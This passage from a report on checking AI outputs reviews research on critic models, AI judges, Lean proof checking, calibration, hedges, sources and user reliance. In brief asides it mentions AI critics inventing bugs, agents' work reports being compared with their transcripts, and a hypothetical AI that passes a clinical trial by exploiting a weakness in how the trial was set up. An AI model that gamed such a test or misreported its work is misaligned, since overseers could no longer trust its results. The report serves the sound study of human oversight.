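where λ sets how much a longer critique is worth. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and criticises two passages, while another scores 1.4 and criticises five. With λ = 0.1 the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the shorter one wins. With λ = 0.3 they are 2.6 and 2.9, so the longer one wins. Longer critiques tend to contain more real bugs but also more invented ones and more trivial complaints.

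People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer invented ones. Their critiques were more thorough than those of people without help, and other contractors preferred them more than 60% of the time. The contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and often deleted some, but less often added their own. This supports Leike's claim that it is easier to judge a reported flaw than to find one. It also suggests that when CriticGPT missed a bug, the person usually missed it too.

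OpenAI acknowledged that it had trained CriticGPT on short answers and on errors that could be pinpointed in one place. It would be less help with a business plan whose assumptions each look reasonable but together imply that the firm will run out of money in March. Models have improved a lot since 2024, but a critic can still miss many errors, as the AI reviewers of agents' patches did. Critics did better at comparing agents' work reports with their transcripts, because they had a record to check against.

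### Experts who noticed errors but kept their scores

A critic's comments need checking too. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) studied how well experts do this when an AI judge helps them assess teaching videos. The judge, built on a Gemini 3 model, watches a video and scores ten aspects of it from 1 to 5, with reasons. These aspects include its accuracy and whether the vocabulary suits the intended pupils.

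Dong and colleagues had 12 experts, all with university degrees and teaching experience, first score 12 videos on their own. The experts then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones that were at least two points off, which left 26 usable planted errors. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores.

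The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. Bigger errors were easier to spot, but the experts still caught only 55% of the errors that were off by four points, the largest amount possible.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI scores are badly wrong. At these rates, experts would object to 44 of the wrong scores and 90 of the correct ones, so only about a third of their objections would be justified. Of the 866 scores they did not object to, 56 would still be wrong, which is an error rate of about 6.5%, down from 10% before the review.

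The experts seldom changed their own scores, doing so in 21% of cases when the AI's score was a planted error and in 17% when it was correct. This reluctance mostly protected them from the planted errors, because they had formed a view before they saw the AI's, but it also meant that they often ignored good advice. People who see the AI's answer first, as most users do, have no earlier judgement to fall back on.

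When the researchers left the AI's scores unaltered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after the experts saw them. Some of this improvement may come from scoring the videos a second time, since no group rescored them without AI. The scores treated as correct also came from a single researcher who had read the AI's comments. Measured against scores based only on the experts' first round, the improvement shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

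The AI judge helped most clearly with a biology video that wrongly said a cell copies its DNA during prophase I, a stage of cell division. The cell copies it before division starts. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge flagged the mistake, and anyone could then look up the right answer in a textbook. Dong and colleagues found at most 16 cases in which the AI flagged something the experts had overlooked, and some of those may just be differences of opinion.

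### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a program can check every step of an argument by applying fixed rules, so nobody has to trust a critic's judgement. Programs that check a travel plan against a timetable work the same way.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after posting them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

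About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for a proof checker called Lean, but the three withdrawn ones did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post. This is weak evidence for Lean on its own, because a single error caused all three withdrawals and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code. How Lean works is a better reason to trust it.

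A person or a model writes a statement and its proof in the Lean programming language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and results it has already checked. If someone writes a plus where there should be a minus, a later step no longer follows and the kernel rejects the proof. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that proofs can build on a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

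The kernel can have bugs too, and people found one in 2026. But it is small enough for experts to examine closely, and de Moura (2026) notes in *Lean* that anyone can export a proof and check it again with a separate program.

Writing formal proofs used to take far too long for everyday use. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's agents produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how mathematicians can now have a model translate their own papers into Lean to look for mistakes.

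### Whether Lean proved what was meant

Lean certifies that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to confirm that this is the statement they care about. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number greater than 2. Xena shows a version in Lean that looks right but uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. This makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

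This mistake would be noticed, because Lean will not accept a proof of a false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous. For example, if someone accidentally restricted Fermat's Last Theorem to n = 3, Lean would accept a correct proof, and a reader who saw only that it had been accepted might think the whole theorem was proved.

OpenAI's manuscripts include 290 results with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code always covered the main theorem, but anyone who counts a manuscript as verified because it comes with Lean code will sometimes be wrong.

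An expert can usually compare a statement with its Lean version quickly, but some statements depend on many definitions. The company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the result has 43.1 million lines and that the work exposed a problem in a published human argument. A person would have to read only about 5,600 of those lines, the definitions, to know exactly what the theorem says, but the Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

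The proof is evidence that the definitions are right, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove. Reading the definitions is still worthwhile if later work will rely on them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven Lean experts (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) support translating much more of mathematics into Lean but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. If a definition in a shared library means something slightly different from what its name suggests, every theorem that uses it can pass the checker and still mislead readers.

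Running the check can also take a more powerful computer than an ordinary user has. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at the company's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Outside mathematics, writing down the right statement to prove is often the hardest part. Wentworth imagines hiring a contractor to write part of an app. A proof could in principle show that the code does what the customer wants, but stating formally what the customer wants takes at least as much work as writing the code, and a security expert would still question the proof's assumptions. An AI could also present a proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for Wentworth, but Wentworth could not tell whether the proof's assumptions about what makes a refrigerator good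 were right.

### A verified answer that nobody understands

Even a correct proof of the right statement may not give people everything they need. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) discusses an example by the mathematician Terence Tao. An AI produces a cancer treatment that comes with a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a large clinical trial, but no human understands how the AI found it. Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking it. Critics replied that a patient with advanced cancer would obviously welcome it.

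Hullman thinks this reply overlooks what happens when something goes wrong. The AI might have passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in how the trial was set up. If so, somebody has to find the weakness, work out which patients it affects and decide what to do. If a paper's authors can't explain its claims, readers have nobody to ask when a claim fails. On this view, people need understanding to correct mistakes and to answer for the work.

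The argument is stronger for medicine than for pure mathematics. A theorem that Lean has checked will stay true, and people can use it without following the proof. A certificate for a drug can cover only a simplified description of the body, which may leave out whatever later harms a patient. A dying patient may reasonably take the drug anyway, but a hospital that gives it to thousands of people also needs someone who can work out why some of them are getting worse.

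## Showing users when to trust an answer

Most people have neither a trained critic nor a proof checker to help them when they read a model's answer. It is easier to give them a signal with the answer, such as a confidence percentage, an "I'm not sure", a link or a warning. Ideally, the signal would lead users to check the answers that are likely to be wrong and skip checking the rest. This only works if the signal differs between right and wrong answers and users respond to the difference.

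### Calibration and what it leaves out

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a perfectly calibrated model gives many answers at 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. To measure calibration, researchers group answers by confidence and find the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of right answers. The average of these gaps, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

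In an invented test of 100 questions, a model does as follows:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 |

The average gap is

60/100 × 0.15 + 40/100 × 0 = 0.09

The model got 69 of the 100 questions right. Suppose a second model gives the same answers but states 69% confidence for every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its percentage doesn't help users decide which answers to check. The first model is less well calibrated but more useful, because its answers are wrong 40% of the time when it states 60% confidence and 25% of the time when it states 90%.

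Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, usually with a number called the AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. In the example there are 69 × 31 = 2,139 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 16 = 720 of them, and 1,059 are ties, so the AUC is

(720 + 1,059/2) / 2,139 ≈ 0.58

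The second model scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, while a perfect signal would score 1. Both measures require ground truth, so they can't be computed for tasks without a correct answer, such as writing a birthday poem.

### Where a model's confidence comes from

On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities that a model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token. For a short written answer, they can ask the model whether the answer is true and use the probability it assigns to "true". Chat products don't usually display these numbers.

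One way to estimate a model's confidence in an answer is to ask it for a percentage. Another, which takes more effort, is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If seven answers out of ten name the same city, the estimated confidence is 70%. This works without access to the model's probabilities, but asking ten times takes ten times as much computation as asking once, and a model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it every time.

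Token probabilities can be a fairly good guide to whether a model's answer is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured an AUC of about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions, and 0.78 for a version of GPT-4o on trivia.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tests more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks that require long outputs with only one correct version, such as multiplying two matrices or working out what a program returns. Token probabilities did better than stated percentages on both calibration and discrimination. Some earlier studies had found stated percentages to be better calibrated, so the ranking may depend on the task.

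Amit and colleagues also compared models with and without training to reason at length, and with and without prompts to reason step by step. On average, the share of correct output was 78% higher with reasoning than without it in the same model, and calibration was 61% better, but discrimination was 23% worse. Calibration improved because accuracy rose. A model that states 95% for every answer has a gap of 0.25 between its confidence and its accuracy if it is right 70% of the time, and only 0.03 if it is right 92% of the time. Its percentages don't help users tell right answers from wrong ones in either case. So reasoning reduces errors but makes the model's confidence less useful for finding those that remain.

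### One number for a long document

Suppose a report contains 50 facts, each with an independent 98% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is

0.98^50 ≈ 36%

A model could correctly state 98% confidence in a typical fact in a report, or 36% confidence that the whole report is correct. The report would sound safe with the first number and hopeless with the second, but users still wouldn't know which facts to check. For advice or a plan, it isn't clear what the percentage would refer to, since a plan can have correct prices and a bad schedule.

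A separate score for each fact would be more useful, but Amit and colleagues found that models produce such scores poorly. Within a single output, the AUC for individual items, such as one number in a matrix, was between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models. Scores for whole lines were more reliable. A score can also perform well across many documents by separating easy tasks from hard ones, yet fail to show which line is wrong in the document the user is reading.

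The model was also more likely to make a mistake when its output already contained mistakes. When 15% of the earlier items in an output were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. This could mean that some tasks were harder than others, so the researchers edited outputs from a task in which the model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner. When they planted errors in the earlier part, the model got more of the later letters wrong, even though the right letters did not depend on the earlier ones. Reports are very different from DNA sequences, but a reader who finds a mistake in a report has some reason to read the pages after it more carefully.

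### What people believe when they read an answer

Even a good signal of whether a model's answer is right doesn't help users who can't see it. Steyvers and colleagues had 301 people in the United States estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person saw 40 questions with the model's answers and usually its explanations, but not its token probabilities. With ordinary explanations, people told right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60. They also overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers, partly because the researchers had balanced the questions across levels of model confidence. The models therefore got only 50% to 63% right, and anyone used to better performance would have guessed too high.

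In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the model's explanations and how sure they sounded ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure"). People were more confident in an answer when its explanation sounded surer or was longer, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right from wrong. To estimate what would happen if a model's wording matched its token probabilities, the researchers kept only the judgements where the two matched. In this subset, people were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers. The result is promising, but nobody in the experiment used a model that worked this way.

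Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answer. Matching the model's wording to its confidence did not make participants' answers more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help someone find a better one. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. A hedge is therefore most useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask somebody else.

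Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time if it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% if it began "I am certain it's". They relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and on "I'm pretty certain it's" 80%, though most speakers would use the two interchangeably. The published percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so some of the difference between 52% and 80% may be chance.

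Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges in a more realistic setting in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. According to a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, people looked for medical information with a search engine built on a language model, and some wrong answers came with a first-person or impersonal expression of doubt. The hedges reduced over-reliance (accepting wrong output). However, a hedge can help only if the model uses it mainly when it is likely to be wrong. If "I'm not sure" appears on every answer, users will either ignore it or reject many good answers.

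### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Most answers come with an explanation, and many now come with links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of each on 308 people. Each person answered eight yes-or-no style questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was right on four of them. The researchers drew the questions from books of surprising facts for children and kept those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta:

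| Theta's answer came with | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Three sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without help, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because the questions had surprising answers. Explanations made people accept more of both, while sources helped them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

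The design that leads to the most right answers depends on how accurate the model is. Theta was right half the time, and people who saw only sources did best, getting about 53% right. If the model were right 90% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, people who saw both would do best, at about 74%, compared with 69% for sources alone. Accepting every answer would get them 90%.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Opening sources may explain only part of this gap, because careful people may be more likely both to open links and to answer correctly. The sources in the study were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. If a model's mistake comes from a bad web page, opening the page will seem to confirm it.

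Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make the share about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. Because only three questions had contradictory explanations, the subjects of those questions could account for part of the gap.

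Training may remove this kind of clue. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model's explanations help readers, mostly other language models, judge its answers. In one test with school arithmetic, readers had accepted some wrong answers when they saw no explanation. When they saw explanations from a small model trained only on examples, they rejected 72% of these answers. After the model had also trained on people's preferences, they rejected 60%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the preference training made the wrong explanations more fluent. Explanations from more accurate models were no better at helping readers find errors, and were often worse.

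Adding calibrated expressions of confidence didn't help in these tests either. Getting new information did help, for example by comparing an explanation with the model's other attempts at the same problem or checking its facts elsewhere. In another test, 19 students correctly judged 84% of competition mathematics answers without an explanation and 81% with one, so the explanations added little for people who could already do the work.

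### Fewer accepted errors, but no better decisions

A warning can make people accept fewer errors without helping them judge which answers are wrong. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas in one photographed jar and jellybeans in another. People answered alone, then answered again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which could be good or bad. They earned a bonus for accurate answers.

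One group saw the plain advice. The second also saw a disclaimer, and the third saw highlights on words where the model's uncertainty was high. The fourth saw indirect advice, which gave the reasoning but left participants to work out the answer it supported.

All this reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which means accepting right output and rejecting wrong output. People also rejected more good advice, which is under-reliance. An invented example shows how the two errors can cancel out. Suppose a person's first answer differs from the model's on 100 questions, and the model is right on 50 of them and the person on the other 50:

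| | Without a warning | With a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows right advice | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Follows wrong advice | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 40% |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 40% |
| Good decisions in total | 60 | 60 |

The warning stops people from accepting ten errors but also leads them to reject good advice ten times. It may still be worthwhile if accepting an error does more harm than rejecting good advice, as with the dose of a medicine. But the warning becomes less useful as models improve. If the model were right on 90 of these questions and people still followed right and wrong advice at the same rates, the warning would reduce good decisions from 76 to 60.

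The one exception to the general result was that the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance on the logic questions, though not on the jars. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and made people's impressions of the advice worse. One difficulty is that a model can be unsure about a word without being unsure about the facts, for example when it could equally well write "big" or "large". Indirect advice helped people stick to their own correct answers but took significantly longer to read. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more when they had made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice.

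The general disclaimers on real AI products are usually less effective than specific warnings. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. In another study, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. This makes sense because a specific warning gives people a reason to check some answers and not others. But a developer has to find out where the model fails before writing one.

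### Arguments for both sides and evidence beside the answer

An explanation usually supports the answer it accompanies. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports what happens when people also see the case against that answer. The researchers divided 125 high school graduates into five groups. Each person judged answers to eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve, and half of the answers were wrong.

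| What people saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. False trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47.3%.

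The groups were also small. With 25 people judging four wrong answers each, chance alone could easily have produced the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments. Two-sided arguments are still worth trying, since a user can get them by asking the model for the strongest case against its answer.

Another option is to put the evidence next to the answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge a fact-checking system's verdicts on eight claims, for example that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. All three groups saw the verdict and the system's certainty as a percentage, and two groups also saw an explanation. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window. For each claim, people decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

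About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none, probably in part because the documents were one click away and the task was to assess claims. In Kim's experiment, by comparison, people opened a link in only about a quarter of the answers that had links.

Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation did not significantly change these rates, but participants who were given an explanation opened fewer documents. The study can't show how much the evidence helped, because every group had access to it. Participants could also choose more research without having to do it, unlike someone with a deadline. Still, the result suggests that people will read evidence when it is short and easy to reach. Many participants wanted to know who had written the documents, information the researchers had deliberately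 left out, and some treated statistics as a sign of a reliable source.

### Recommendations with no right answer

Calibration can't help with a question such as whether a student should buy a laptop or a tablet, because no answer key exists. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose to test whether the recommendation changes when the question does. They call the result a reliance certificate. It has four levels of tests, shown here with a question adapted from the paper:

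| Test | Example | If the recommendation changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the question | "Is a laptop or a tablet better for college students?", asked ten more times | The model gives no real support for either option |
| Reword it | "Is a tablet or a laptop worse for college students?" | The same |
| Narrow it | "... for engineering students?" | The advice depends on details the user should settle first |
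| Widen or shift it | "... for high school students?" | The advice holds for this question but not beyond it |

A recommendation that passes all four tests gets the strongest rating. The tests take about 30 extra queries per question, and another model writes the variations. So far the method works only for choices between two options.

Vardi and Sedoc tried it on 100 questions with seven models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed to give stable support for its recommendation on 25 questions and earned the strongest rating on 36. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, failed on 81. The tests also showed that models can state high confidence in unstable recommendations. Two models reported 100% confidence when asked whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a hall with 100 seats or 750 for a hall with 1,000, but changed their recommendation when the researchers repeated or reworded the question.

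To test whether the ratings were meaningful, the researchers asked about 20 people to answer each question. People agreed with one another more on questions where a model's recommendation had a stronger rating, and this pattern was clear for six of the seven models. But people's agreement is an imperfect measure of whether an answer is right. They split 14 to 8 on whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy, even though the answer is clear.

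A second test used 40 questions for which experts had set or confirmed the proper ratings in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating matched the experts' on 60% of the questions. On questions where the experts preferred one option, all the models that gave stable support for a recommendation had picked that option. This is encouraging, though these 40 questions, on which experts had clear opinions, are not typical of what people ask.

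Stability cannot show that a recommendation is right. Suppose a model has learned an outdated tax rule and therefore advises shop owners to lease their vans. It will give the same wrong advice however they phrase the question. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn the strongest rating for everything. Testing only some of the possible variations can also make a recommendation look better supported than it is, but never less.

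For example, suppose that 70% of a model's recommendations are good, and that 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones pass every test. The share of passing recommendations that are good is

0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 78%

That is only slightly better than the 70% the user started with. A failed test is more informative, because only 37% of the recommendations that fail are good. It can also show what to find out next. If the advice changes for engineering students, for example, the buyer should think about which software the course requires. Anyone can run a simple version of this test by asking the question again in a new conversation with the options in reverse order.

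### Claims that readers can trace

Answers that depend on facts can be designed to make those facts easier to check. The blog post *Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"* proposes that a model should answer with an exact quotation from a primary source instead of a paraphrase. The model would name the person who wrote or said it and include enough context to understand it. Users could click to open the full document at the quoted passage, and a small, fast model would check that the quotation matches the source word for word. The answering model would also label any conclusions of its own and say when it found no reliable source.

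This would have caught the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, because there would have been no document to open. With the relevant passages in front of them, the lawyers could also have seen quickly that most of the real decisions they cited didn't support their points.

Nobody has tested the proposal on users, though the experiments on sources and evidence suggest it would help. It is easiest to apply when somebody has already written the required fact down clearly. The post's author concedes that most requests call for explanation or synthesis, where the model has to combine sources and then check its text against them. Another obstacle is that some chatbots, according to commenters, have instructions to keep quotations very short, probably for copyright reasons. A commenter who tried the approach liked asking for excerpts because the models' own summaries tended to be vague.

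Tracing claims can't reveal what an answer omits, such as the four months of repairs in the example of the swimming pool.

### What ten correct answers prove

Users can also gather their own evidence by checking some of a model's answers and recording the results. This is better than a general impression, because people remember striking failures and forget routine successes, or the reverse. But it takes a long record to establish that errors are rare.

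Suppose someone checks ten answers and all ten are right. If the model's error rate on such questions were 5%, the chance of this result would be

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

A model that is wrong 5% of the time will, more often than not, answer ten questions in a row correctly. A model with a 20% error rate would do so 11% of the time. If a user initially considered error rates of 1% and 5% equally likely, ten correct answers would raise the probability of the lower rate only from 50% to 60%.

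To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, the user needs enough correct answers in a row that a 5% error rate would produce such a run less than one time in twenty:

0.95^n < 0.05, so n ≥ 59

For other low error rates, the number of error-free checks needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate, so ruling out a rate of 1% or more takes about 300.

These calculations assume that the user picks answers at random. Someone who checks only suspicious answers will overestimate the error rate and miss the errors that look convincing. The answers should also come from the same kind of task, since 59 correct train times are weak evidence that answers about contract law are correct. Checking 59 facts from one report gives weaker evidence than checking 59 facts from different reports, because errors tend to occur together. If the model changes, the old record may no longer apply.

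The record also includes only the errors that the user recognises. If they catch 60% of the errors in the answers they check, a model with an 8.3% error rate will appear to have a 5% error rate. Then 59 checks that find no errors rule out only rates above about 8%, and lowering that limit to 5% takes 99 such checks.

Tracking how often a model is right is realistic for someone who asks it dozens of factual questions a week and can look up the answers. They can also record the model's stated confidence and check whether about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Someone who needs two contracts a year will never collect enough cases to judge the model this way, and would do better to have a lawyer read both.
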